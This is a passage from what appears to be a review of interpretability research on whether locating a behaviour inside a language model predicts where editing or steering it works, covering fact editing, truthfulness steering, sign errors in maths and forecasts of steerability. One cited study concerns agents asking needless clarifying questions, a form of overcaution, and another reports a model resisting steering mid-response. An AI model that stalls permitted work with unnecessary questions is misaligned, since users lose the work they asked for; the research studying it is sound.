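If tracing shows where to edit, the facts with the largest tracing effect at a layer should be the easiest to change at that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing within layers 4 to 9 still changed these facts.

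Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both gave 0.948, so tracing explained an additional 0.1% of the variance once the layer was known.

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Most of the 0.947 presumably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. However, the result does not depend on ROME alone. Across all the editing methods and problems the researchers tried, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left plenty unexplained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The researchers also found no useful relationship when they scored edits on paraphrased prompts or on damage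 to similar facts, or when they used a second dataset, an older model (GPT2-XL) or a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

The comparison may have been unfair, because tracing and editing are different tasks. Tracing restores a true answer when the input is damaged, while ROME inserts a false answer when the input is intact. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing problem to make it more like tracing. The table shows them for a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

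| Editing problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error Injection (the original problem) | Intact | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noised subject | Make "Spain" more likely |

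The experiments tested each editing problem with ROME, MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. Tracing was most useful for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it explained about 3% more of the variance than the layer alone, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. Fact Amplification has the same aim but leaves the prompt intact, so the noise seems to connect tracing with Fact Forcing. Tracing therefore helps only partly, and on a problem of little practical use. Even for Fact Forcing, a researcher would do better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

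The most surprising result is that knowing where a fact is located didn't help with Fact Erasure. It might be possible to insert a new fact anywhere, but knowing a fact's location should help to delete it.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing address different questions: where activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and where a change to the weights will best alter its output. Their tentative explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. But they note that swapping layers badly damages a transformer, so it ought to matter where information enters.

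Tracing may have helped to choose which token to edit, though not which layer. It drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. All of this evidence comes from short factual prompts and from models that are small and old by current standards, and Hase and colleagues warn against extending it to other kinds of knowledge.

### Successful edits did not confirm the location

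Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They started from inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method by Li and colleagues for making models more truthful. ITI trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. It then steers each selected head with the difference between its average activations on true and false answers.

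Wang and Veitch applied this to Alpaca-7B with TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They selected 16 of the model's 1,024 heads and scored its answers by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so that the model could not score well by giving noncommittal answers. As a control, they steered 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way. Steering the located heads produced much better scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this is strong evidence that the located heads are special.

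But the located heads may have done better only because they received better edits. ITI chooses its heads and builds its steering vectors from the same activations. The difference between the average activations for true and false answers is likely to be a clean steering vector where a probe can easily separate the two, but may be mostly noise where the probe does badly. A random head could therefore fail because of a poor vector, even if a better edit there would have worked.

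To rule this out, the comparison has to use the best edit available at each site. The claim that researchers can control truthfulness only from certain heads implies that no edit elsewhere would work as well, and the failure of one weak edit is poor evidence for that. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edits. Leaving out the MLP, as they do, the edited output of a layer is

r′ = r + ⟨a, o⟩ Σ W_h b_h, summed over the chosen heads h

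Here r is the normal output, o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, and b_h is a learned direction for that head. The inner product ⟨a, o⟩ sets the strength of the edit for each input. The training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones. The researchers also trained an edit with no restriction on the heads, which achieved a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness.

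With trained edits, the 16 located heads did about as well as the unrestricted edit. The random sets, the same ones that had failed under ITI, were often just as good. To test whether 16 heads gave the training too much freedom, Wang and Veitch trained an edit on each of 24 randomly sampled single heads. Five of the 24 edits were as effective as the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

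A likely reason is that all heads write to the same residual stream. Each head in Alpaca-7B can write to a subspace with up to 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, and this subspace may often include a direction that affects truthfulness in later layers.

The single-head edits were not fully local. Training restricted where each edit could write, but the vector a that sets its strength could still read from every head in the layer. A stricter test would confine both reading and writing to the same head. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one small model. Even so, it shows that an edit at one head can control a behaviour almost as well as any edit could, even when the model doesn't represent the behaviour there.

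The result removes one piece of evidence for localisation, but it does not show that the located heads are irrelevant to how the model normally answers. Trained edits to those heads still had a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers rather than what the model writes. The blog version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* goes further and argues that no useful sense of localisation is compatible with a site being only as good as a random one. This seems too strong, because the model could ordinarily rely on information from a head even if a trained edit elsewhere can override it.

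### Better localisation methods and what they were compared with

Other ways of locating a behaviour might find better sites to edit than tracing and linear probes do. Three studies from 2026 are relevant. It matters whether each study compared edits at its chosen sites with optimised edits at random sites, because that comparison changed the result for truthfulness.

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, select heads by their effect on whole responses. They take two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "What is truth?" with an instruction to respond in prose or in verse, and have the model answer both. Then they run the prose prompt, replace one head's activation with its value from the verse prompt, and compute

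IE = log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

One way to choose which attention heads to steer is to score them by patching or with probes and take those with the highest scores. Researchers tested this on three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: making the model refuse, making it less sycophantic, and making it write in verse. A response counted as a success only if a language model judged that it showed the intended behaviour and gave it full marks for relevance and fluency. Averaged over tasks, models, steering methods and settings, the success rate was 0.40 for heads selected by patching, 0.34 for those selected by probes and 0.27 for random heads.

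This study did include trained edits at random heads, and they narrowed the gap between the new method and its rivals. The study made 18 comparisons for each type of edit, half against probes and half against random heads. With a difference-of-means vector, at least one version of the new method significantly beat its rivals in 17 of the 18. With ReFT, which trains the edit, that fell to 8. Against random heads alone, at least one version won significantly in all nine comparisons with difference of means and in five of nine with ReFT.

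Localisation still helped in some cases. When Qwen-14B was trained to refuse, ReFT averaged 0.40 on heads selected by patching and 0.05 on random ones. In OLMo-13B, however, random heads averaged 0.43 for verse, compared with 0.33 for heads selected by patching. These figures are averages over a grid of steering strengths and numbers of heads, including settings that worked badly, whereas Wang and Veitch compared the best edits they could find. A set of heads could therefore have a higher average because it works across more settings, even if its best result is no higher. The researchers also used the same 50 prompts per task to select the heads and run these tests. On new datasets, success ranged from 10–30% for reducing sycophancy to 40–80% for refusal.

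*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces ITI's linear probes with a small neural network for each head. The network compresses the head's activations into a short sequence of discrete codes, and the method ranks heads by how well the codes separate true answers from false ones. Across the models tested, this improved truthfulness scores by an average of 20% relative to ITI, and by as much as 81.5%. The largest gain was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI had reduced multiple-choice accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%. Much of that gain came from avoiding ITI's drop, since REAL's accuracy of 44.4% was about four points above the unsteered model's.

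Zhan and colleagues also combined their selected heads with LoFiT, a method that learns its steering vectors. For Llama-7B, multiple-choice accuracy was as follows:

| Steering vectors | Heads chosen by the original method | Heads chosen by REAL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Difference of means (ITI) | 27.4% | 34.3% |
| Learned (LoFiT) | 54.5% | 55.9% |

Choosing better heads added about seven points when the vectors were simple averages but only 1.4 when the vectors were learned, which fits the explanation that localisation partly makes up for a weak edit. Learning the vectors mattered far more than choosing the heads. For written answers, however, switching to REAL's heads in Llama2-7B-Chat raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 12.7% to 21.4% even with learned vectors.

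REAL makes no comparison with random heads, with or without learned vectors. Its closest experiment compares steering the five highest-ranked layers with steering the five lowest-ranked ones, on four other behaviours. Steering the highest-ranked layers gave stronger and more consistent control, but the lowest-ranked layers are an easier baseline to beat than random ones.

The third study, *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), examined unnecessary questions asked by agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf. For example, a user tells the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though there is only one. The researchers labelled these mistakes using a rule-based overseer, whose verdicts they checked against human judgement. They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether the model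 was about to ask.

All five models studied had a layer where changing the activation along the probe's direction turned most unnecessary questions into actions (72% to 100% on new examples). This layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. The effect could depend sharply on the layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intervention changed 97% of decisions at layer 28, 23% at layer 24 and none at layer 20. Noisy vectors are a less convincing explanation for the failures at earlier layers, because the probes could already predict the decision at layers well before those where steering worked. But the researchers did not train edits at the earlier layers, so they cannot rule out that a different direction would work there.

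Random directions at the same layers changed at most one decision in 74, but the researchers tested them only at a milder strength. At that strength, the learned direction changed only 12–20% of decisions in four of the models, but 75% in Phi-4.

They then tried to make the correction permanent by fine-tuning. They used the same corrections in two versions, one that could change only a band of layers around the located site and one that could change every layer. An edited model passed if it needed much less intervention, still asked nearly all its legitimate questions, and kept its general abilities. The table shows how many repetitions passed.

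| Model | Located band only | All layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, localised training was clearly better, because training all layers made the model drop too many legitimate questions. In gemma, localised training produced a model that never asked anything, even when the request was ambiguous. Steering had worked at the located site in both models, so success with steering did not predict success with editing the weights. (The researchers' two attempts to predict which models would benefit also failed, a problem that belongs with the wider question of what makes steering succeed.)

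Zavattari and colleagues compared the located band with the whole network, but not with an equally wide band elsewhere. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of location from that of training fewer layers. This matters in gemma, where the edit began to work once the band covered 18 of the 26 layers. In Qwen, a random band of eight layers might also have passed, or it might have failed, which would have been the strongest evidence yet that location matters for weight editing.

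### Four different claims about a site

Much of the disagreement comes from using "located" for several different claims, each of which needs its own test:

- The site carries information about the behaviour. A probe can read the relevant variable from its activations on new examples.
- The site is necessary. The behaviour fails when researchers remove the site's contribution and leave the rest of the model alone.
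- The site suffices for control. An intervention there, with no change elsewhere, produces the intended behaviour.
- The site is the best place to intervene. No other site of similar size gives better control or fewer side effects when each receives the best edit that researchers can find for it.

Information can be readable at a location that has little control over the behaviour. Zavattari and colleagues trained a second probe to read whether a request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, this probe usually gave the right answer even when the model went on to ask an unnecessary question. Changing this information made almost no difference. Moving the activation firmly towards "unambiguous" removed at most one of 74 unnecessary questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. An engineer who tried to fix these models by improving their detection of ambiguity would be working on a part that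 already functions. A location can also control behaviour when little information is readable there, as the five single heads in Alpaca-7B show.

Knowing which heads are necessary for a response is also a poor guide to which heads can change it, at least in the one comparison available. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also ranked heads by setting each to zero and measuring how far this moved the model from its original response towards the contrasting one. Steering the heads selected by this test succeeded 26% of the time on average, about the same as steering random heads. The test may have missed some heads that matter, since other components can compensate for a missing one. But a head can also be necessary for producing a response even if steering it can't turn that response into a different one.

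Causal tracing does not fit neatly under any of the four claims. If restoring an activation brings back the answer after noise has corrupted the subject tokens, that activation is enough to recover the answer. The intact model may not need it, since restoring a different activation might also have worked. The test also doesn't change any weights, so there was never a strong reason to expect it to find the best layer to edit.

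The claim that a site is the best place to intervene is the most useful for control and the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing the site with the alternatives. Whether the claim holds also depends on the direction of the edit within the site. At the located layer in gemma, editing along the direction that predicted unnecessary questions changed 9 of 76 decisions at the milder strength. Editing along a control direction, taken from the difference between instructions to always ask and to never ask, changed all 76.

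Side effects can also change the ranking. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that the methods that picked out the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding an unscaled steering vector to every head often controlled the behaviour about as well with minimal loss on MMLU, though it sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. For these simple behaviours, an engineer might reasonably steer every head even after finding the ones that contribute most.

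## Why do some well-located behaviours resist change, and can this be predicted?

The studies of facts and truthfulness compared sites within one model. Researchers can also test whether localisation predicts controllability by locating the same behaviour in several models and applying the same intervention to each. If it does, the intervention should work best in the models where the behaviour is most sharply located. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, ran this test on sign errors in mathematics, which are suitable because each is a single wrong token in an otherwise correct solution.

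### Collecting and locating sign errors

A 4×4 determinant can be expanded into four smaller determinants, combined with alternating signs. In one solution, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus before the third term instead of a plus, so the term contributed +120 rather than −120. The model did the rest of the arithmetic correctly and answered 323 instead of 83. The second task was integration by parts, where each use of the formula ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du puts a new minus sign inside the previous step.

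The first stage was a prompting study. The researchers asked each of five open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, to work out 675 to 4,050 determinants and 1,294 integrals, showing every step. They compared the final answers with exact solutions. Language models acting as judges then found the first wrong value in each failed solution and kept the case only if that value had the right size but the wrong sign. A script checked the position of the sign in the text. This produced 1,528 errors and 1,725 correct solutions in which the researchers marked a sign at the same kind of step. They used 1,000 of these cases to choose layers and set pass marks, and kept the other 2,253 for testing.

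To locate the errors, they ran each model on its own written solution up to the token before the sign. At every layer, they used the logit lens to compute the sign lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. They counted an error as late if its lead peaked in the last quarter of the network. The share of late errors ranged from 70% to 100% across the ten model-task pairs, excluding cases where the final lead was below two logits.

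They then measured how much each layer contributed to the lead. Because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying one MLP's output by the difference between the output weights for "−" and "+" gives that MLP's direct contribution. In each model, they picked the two or three late layers that contributed most.

This evidence shows where the models produce signs, but not what causes the errors. Correct signs also peaked late in nearly every pair, as did signs in plain subtraction problems in four of the five models. We should expect a late peak for almost any choice of next token. The logit lens may also place a decision later than it happens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of question, and the logit lens recovered no correct answers in the first 16 layers. Yet for one kind, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, a small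 trained network recovered 91% of the answers from layer 5. The trained network may have learned part of the task itself, but an earlier layer could still determine which sign comes next in a form that the logit lens can't read.

### Subtracting the sign direction

The sign direction comes from the model's output weights. It is the weight vector for "−" minus the one for "+", adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled to length one. If d̂ is this direction and h is the output of a chosen MLP at the token before the sign, the intervention is

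h′ = h − α(h·d̂)d̂

With α = 1, this removes the part of the output along the sign direction, and with α = 3, it reverses that part and doubles its size. Agarwal and colleagues applied it at two layers in each model, to errors where the model had written a minus. They counted a flip when the other sign had the higher logit after steering. The table gives the results at α = 3 for all the cases they steered. The "push" is the average change in the sign lead, in logits.

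| Model | Late errors, determinants | Push, determinants | Flipped, determinants | Push, integration | Flipped, integration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | −6.2 | 33 of 84 (39%) | −6.3 | 33 of 61 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | −7.8 | 11 of 39 (28%) | −7.4 | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | −4.5 | 42 of 121 (35%) | −17.9 | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | −0.7 | 62 of 185 (34%) | −6.8 | 69 of 91 (76%) |
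| Phi-4-14B | 97% | −8.8 | 6 of 173 (3%) | −14.9 | 4 of 108 (4%) |

On the held-out cases, the share of flips ranged from 4% for Phi to 93% for Llama on integration (13 of 14). A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of all 923 cases. This rules out general disturbance as the cause but little else, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the sign direction. Qwen's figure for determinants leaves out 63 of its 102 minus errors, whose lead had peaked in the first few layers.

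Phi had the largest share of late errors and the fewest flips, so lateness did not predict control. But lateness hardly varied between models, and it is only one meaning of "well located". Another is how few layers produce the behaviour, and by that standard Phi was the least localised model. About fifteen of its layers contributed to the wrong sign, and the two that the researchers steered supplied only 19% of the total MLP contribution on determinants and 26% on integration. This spread is visible in Agarwal and colleagues' own chart of layer contributions, although they write that no localisation map shows why models differ.

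The researchers had also registered their predictions before scoring the held-out cases, and 23 of the 29 scored predictions held, including one that steering would flip at most 10% of Phi's errors. However, they had set the pass marks using earlier cases, in which Phi had already resisted steering. That prediction's success therefore shows that Phi's resistance extends to new problems, but not that anyone could have inferred the resistance from the behaviour's location. Four of the six failed predictions concerned Gemma, and the paper is inconsistent about which of Gemma's layers the researchers had fixed in advance.

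### The direction encodes "minus", not "wrong"

An intervention that flips wrong minus signs might be correcting errors, or it might be removing minus signs in general. Applying the same subtraction to correct solutions helps distinguish the two. In Llama, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants and none of 72 correct plus signs. In Qwen, it broke 66 of 159 correct minus signs and none of 29 correct plus signs. In Mistral, it also broke 42 of 53 correct plus signs, so its effect there was not specific to minus signs.

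The direction therefore encodes that a sign is a minus, but not whether the minus is right. Editing it would be useless as a repair because, although 33 of Llama's 42 flips on determinants corrected the solution and only 9 damaged it, the same edit destroyed 95% of the correct minus signs.

Activation patching led to a similar conclusion. The researchers averaged the activations at a chosen layer over correct solutions and copied the result into runs that contained errors. At layer 79 in Llama, this fixed 27 of 189 errors. When they averaged only over correct solutions with the same written sign as the error, it fixed 8, and the lead of the wrong sign grew on average. Most of the first effect therefore came from the mix of signs in the correct solutions. These layers apparently hold little that is specific to errors, so the cause of the wrong choice probably lies elsewhere, perhaps earlier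 in the network.

### Redundancy, self-repair and large margins

Agarwal and colleagues propose several reasons why a located behaviour may resist change, including redundancy. In Qwen on determinants, removing the sign component from any single layer lowered the lead by at most 0.46 logits, but removing it from five layers together lowered it by 2.52. In Llama on integration problems, the strongest single layer accounted for 3.46 logits and five layers for 7.09, out of an average lead of 14.6. Forty random sets of five layers had an average effect of 0.29.

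They connect this to self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues named the hydra effect in 2023. In self-repair, the remaining layers change what they do when one is removed, whereas in redundancy several layers always push the same way, so the others simply keep pushing. Adding up independent layer effects explains most of the sign results. Given the two largest single-layer effects in Qwen, five layers acting independently could account for up to about 2.1 logits of the 2.5-logit joint effect, and in Llama they could account for all of it. Direct evidence of self-repair would be a measured increase in the other layers' contributions after the removal.

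Another possible cause is that some layers oppose each other. Qwen's layers 75 and 78 push towards minus whichever sign the model is about to write, while layer 77 pushes hardest towards plus when the model goes on to write a plus. Intervening on layers 75 and 78 leaves layer 77 unchanged. This could explain why subtraction broke only some of Qwen's correct minus signs, but the researchers did not isolate the effect.

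The best-supported cause of this resistance is the margin, which is the size of the wrong sign's lead over the correct one. In the earlier batch of cases, the median margin was between about 0.5 and 7.5 logits for most models and tasks. For Phi it was 17.8 on determinants, which corresponds to odds of about 50 million to one in favour of the wrong sign. On integration, most of Phi's margins were above 28.

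As the table shows, the push on Phi was the largest of the five on determinants and the second largest on integration, but it did not overturn Phi's lead. The intervention subtracts a multiple of what each layer contributes, so it shrinks large leads in proportion, to a little over half their original size in Phi. The only two errors that flipped in that batch had started with the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75 logits. Redundancy may have protected Phi indirectly, since many layers adding to the same sign would produce a large lead, but it did not block the push.

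This explanation is partly arithmetic, because a flip simply means that the push exceeded the lead. It also makes Phi's resistance a matter of degree. At α = 12, subtraction at a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and at another layer it flipped 29 of 40 integration errors, while the same dose at layer 15 did nothing. The researchers describe this as overpowering the model rather than controlling it, since on integration the average push was larger than any lead in the batch. That seems fair for practical purposes. For explaining the model, though, the result means that the sign direction does affect Phi's output. (Whether a behaviour that nobody can control well could still have a full explanation is a separate question.)

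### The rule about stamps and amplifiers

The researchers also offer a rule for predicting which models will resist steering. They call a layer a stamp if it pushes towards the same sign whatever the model is writing, and an amplifier if it pushes towards whichever sign is already ahead. They report that subtraction works on stamps but amplifiers resist it, so steerability can be predicted from how the sign is written rather than where.

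Their own results contradict this. Llama, which they class as a pure amplifier, flipped in 21 of 26 integration cases, the highest rate in the study. Qwen, the purest stamp, had the second-lowest rates, after Phi. Gemma's layer 58 acts as a stamp on determinant errors and as an amplifier on integration errors, and Gemma flipped more often on integration. Only Phi fits the rule, and it is a mixture of the two types.

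The distinction between a constant push towards minus and an amplifier is better at predicting side effects. Removing the push should not affect wrong plus signs, while weakening an amplifier should affect them too. On determinants, the subtraction flipped 2 of 131 wrong plus signs in Gemma and none of 104 in Qwen, but 29 of 68 in Llama.

In the prompting results, 68% of the errors were minus signs where a plus belonged. Stamps might contribute to this bias, since they all push towards minus, but they do not yet explain it, even though the behavioural and internal findings are both sound. The models with the clearest stamps are not the ones with the strongest bias. On determinants, Qwen made 102 minus errors and 104 plus errors. Across both tasks, minus signs made up 88% of Phi's errors and 86% of Mistral's, although neither model has such clear stamps. The researchers suggest that models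 learn the push towards minus from written mathematics, which puts a sign on negative results but not on positive ones, and they found that one of Qwen's two stamps was already present before chat training.

### Forecasts that need no intervention

If researchers could predict from measurements alone whether steering will control a behaviour, they would not need to run a full steering experiment for every behaviour, layer and strength. The predictions that use the least information rely on measurements researchers can take before they change anything in the model.

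Billa compares how often the logit lens gives the right answer at a given layer with how much a difference-of-means steering vector raises the probability of a chosen answer. Across 24 pairs of contrasting answers, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, in five models. Steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 when the concept was a place's continent, but usually by less than 0.01 for concepts involving odd and even numbers. Logit-lens scores from one model also predicted steering effects in others, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and effects in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

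These are the strongest figures for any predictor here, and they involve no fitting. But Billa built the 24 tests to be similar, with two possible answers and matching templates. Across a more varied set of tasks, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The method also requires one-token answers, and it measures steering with the same output weights that the logit lens uses, which may explain some of the agreement. The method would presumably have failed on Phi, because Phi's signs are very clear in the logit lens at late layers. It measures whether a direction is aligned with the answer, but not how large a margin the direction has to overcome.

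Researchers can also predict how reliably a steering vector will work from the examples they use to build it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector. The first finding makes sense because an average of vectors that point in many directions represents none of them well.

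An earlier paper on the same subject, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found that steering moved between 29% and 43% of samples in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. For the six behaviours that responded worst, the share was around half. However, Braun's evidence concerns whole behaviours in one older model. A researcher who knows that a behaviour steers well on average still can't tell which samples will move in the wrong direction.

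Researchers can try to predict, without running the model, how strongly they must steer with a sparse autoencoder feature to get a fixed effect. *Look Before You Steer*, by Khan, Channawar and colleagues, does this by measuring how many other features in the dictionary point in similar directions and how similar the closest ones are. The rank correlation between this crowding and the steering strength needed reached 0.55 in absolute value for Gemma-2 but only 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the measure predicted whether a feature would work at all but not how much steering it needed. The signal also weakened in deep layers in two of the models. The measure could help to shortlist features, but it is too weak a predictor to set a steering strength.

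### Forecasts from a small trial

Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, compared both approaches on the same data. They built separate steering vectors for each of 3,000 questions from nine public datasets, to make Qwen3-1.7B favour or disfavour an answer. They measured the change in the log-probability of that answer relative to an alternative, and also tracked three questions on related knowledge and four on general abilities. They counted a steering attempt as a clean success if it moved the target answer further than 95% of random directions did, without a comparably large loss on the other questions.

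Clean successes were rare. At the better of the two layers, the best type of vector produced one at some strength in 12.3% of attempts, compared with 8.9% for random directions. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict outcomes at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. The first version used the model's initial confidence and basic descriptions of the question and method. The second added measures of location that resemble Braun's, including how well the vector separated the two answers. The third added the model's response to steering at a strength of only 0.1.

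The table shows AUROC scores for a subset of 500 questions, which were also run on two other small models. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Outcome predicted | Initial confidence and descriptions | Location added | Weak trial added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Clean success | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.783 |
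| Qwen3.5-2B | Clean success | 0.681 | 0.696 | 0.770 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Clean success | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Damage to related knowledge | 0.577 | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Damage to related knowledge | 0.488 | 0.483 | 0.772 |
| Ministral-3-3B | Damage to related knowledge | 0.556 | 0.564 | 0.820 |

Location added almost nothing to the forecasts, and forecasts of damage that used it were still close to chance. The weak trial improved the forecasts in every case. Average scores stayed at about 0.80 to 0.85 when the researchers held out whole datasets or subject areas, so the predictor works on unfamiliar material. But it needs a fresh trial for every new question, and the researchers recalibrated the success thresholds for each model. The measures of location may also be more useful for comparing whole behaviours, as in Braun's study, than single questions.

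Jing and colleagues used the forecasts to decide whether to steer the model on each of 100 new questions, and how strongly. When they tried to suppress an answer, this reduced damage to related knowledge to 1.8%, from 6.0% with one fixed strength. But the method left the model unsteered in about 45% of those cases, and when they tried to strengthen an answer, it did not significantly outperform doing nothing. Steering also did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones when the model wrote freely.

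In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to writing as a caring peer, and produced 1.4 million written responses. A language model labelled each response as under-steered (the concept was missing), successful, or over-steered (the response no longer answered the prompt coherently). As steering grew stronger, the success rate rose and then fell, and the range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts.

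Their predictor needs only the first six steered tokens. It runs the same tokens through the model again without steering and compares the activations from the two runs at several layers and positions. A classifier made of many decision trees then predicts the label. Its performance is measured by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights the three labels equally. With difference-of-means vectors, the score was about 0.80 for concepts seen in training and 0.72 for 30 concepts that were not. With vectors taken from probes, it was between 0.65 and 0.69 for the unseen concepts.

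The classifier caught about 90% of over-steered responses but mistook 20% to 37% of the successes for under-steering. The direction of the change in activations was more informative than its size. Despite these errors, when the researchers used the classifier to rank the possible strengths and tried up to the best 20, they found a successful one almost as often (98%) as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as much text.

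A forecast based on the first few tokens will miss any later change in the response. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B, when steered off topic, sometimes stopped midway, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the task while the steering was still active. This happened in 3.8% of cases, and less often in smaller models. The sign-error study used the same Llama model but scored only one token, so it could not have detected such a recovery.

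Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, measure signals throughout the steered response, so their method is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting. They steered two Gemma-2 models towards nine concepts, such as London or weddings, starting from the words "I think". One of their signals is the branching factor, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. If ten tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the branching factor is ten. It can rise because steering opens up relevant continuations, or because the probabilities are degrading into noise. To separate these cases, they also measure whether the steered activations favour the same words as the steering vector, and how much the steering disrupts attention.

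A regression on these signals explained 47% of the variance in one language model's ratings of the responses and 54% in another's. Jafari and colleagues tested it on held-out runs, but the same concept could appear in both training and test runs, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on new concepts or subject areas. The method could replace the judge, but it would still require generating the response.

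The sign-error study includes a small test of how well a weak dose predicts the effect of a stronger one in a model that resists change. Agarwal and colleagues measured how Phi's lead responded to subtraction in each case and calculated the dose that should reduce it to zero. If the response were proportional to the dose, nearly every error should have been on the verge of flipping. At the calculated doses, subtraction at both layers flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors. Strong doses had only about half to two-thirds of the effect that the weakest dose implied, perhaps because later layers compensated or because the final normalisation rescaled the enlarged activations. A weak trial is better evidence of whether a behaviour can be controlled than its location is, but extrapolating from the trial can greatly underestimate how hard it is to change a model with large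 margins.

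## Does a mechanism found with one set of prompts explain the model's answers to others?

In the sign-error study, one of Gemma's layers behaved differently on determinants than on integration problems, so a description of the layer based only on determinants would have been wrong.

Researchers find a circuit by running a model on particular prompts, often hundreds of sentences generated from a few templates. They then usually call it the circuit for a task, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. But people can word a task in many ways, so this claim goes beyond the evidence unless the circuit also accounts for the model's answers to prompts the researchers did not use to find it.

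### How researchers find a circuit and compare two

Subject-verb agreement is a common test case. After "The book on the table", a model should prefer "is" to "are". Most methods for finding the responsible circuit follow four steps:

1. The researchers pair each clean prompt with an altered one that calls for a different answer, here "The books on the table". They choose a score m for the behaviour, such as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one.
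2. They score each connection between components by how much m changes when that connection carries its value from the altered prompt and the rest of the model processes the clean one. Even the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has 386,713 connections, so most methods estimate these effects from gradients.
3. They average each connection's score over all the prompts, keep the connections with the largest scores, and prune any that no longer lead anywhere.
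4. They run the circuit on held-out prompts, with every connection outside it fixed at its value from the altered prompt, and calculate its faithfulness.

The usual faithfulness score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every connection carrying altered values. If these score 3, 2 and −1 respectively, the circuit's faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. Researchers often enlarge a circuit until it reaches about 0.8.

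Researchers compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the index is 60/140, or 0.43. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's connections would score about 0.03.
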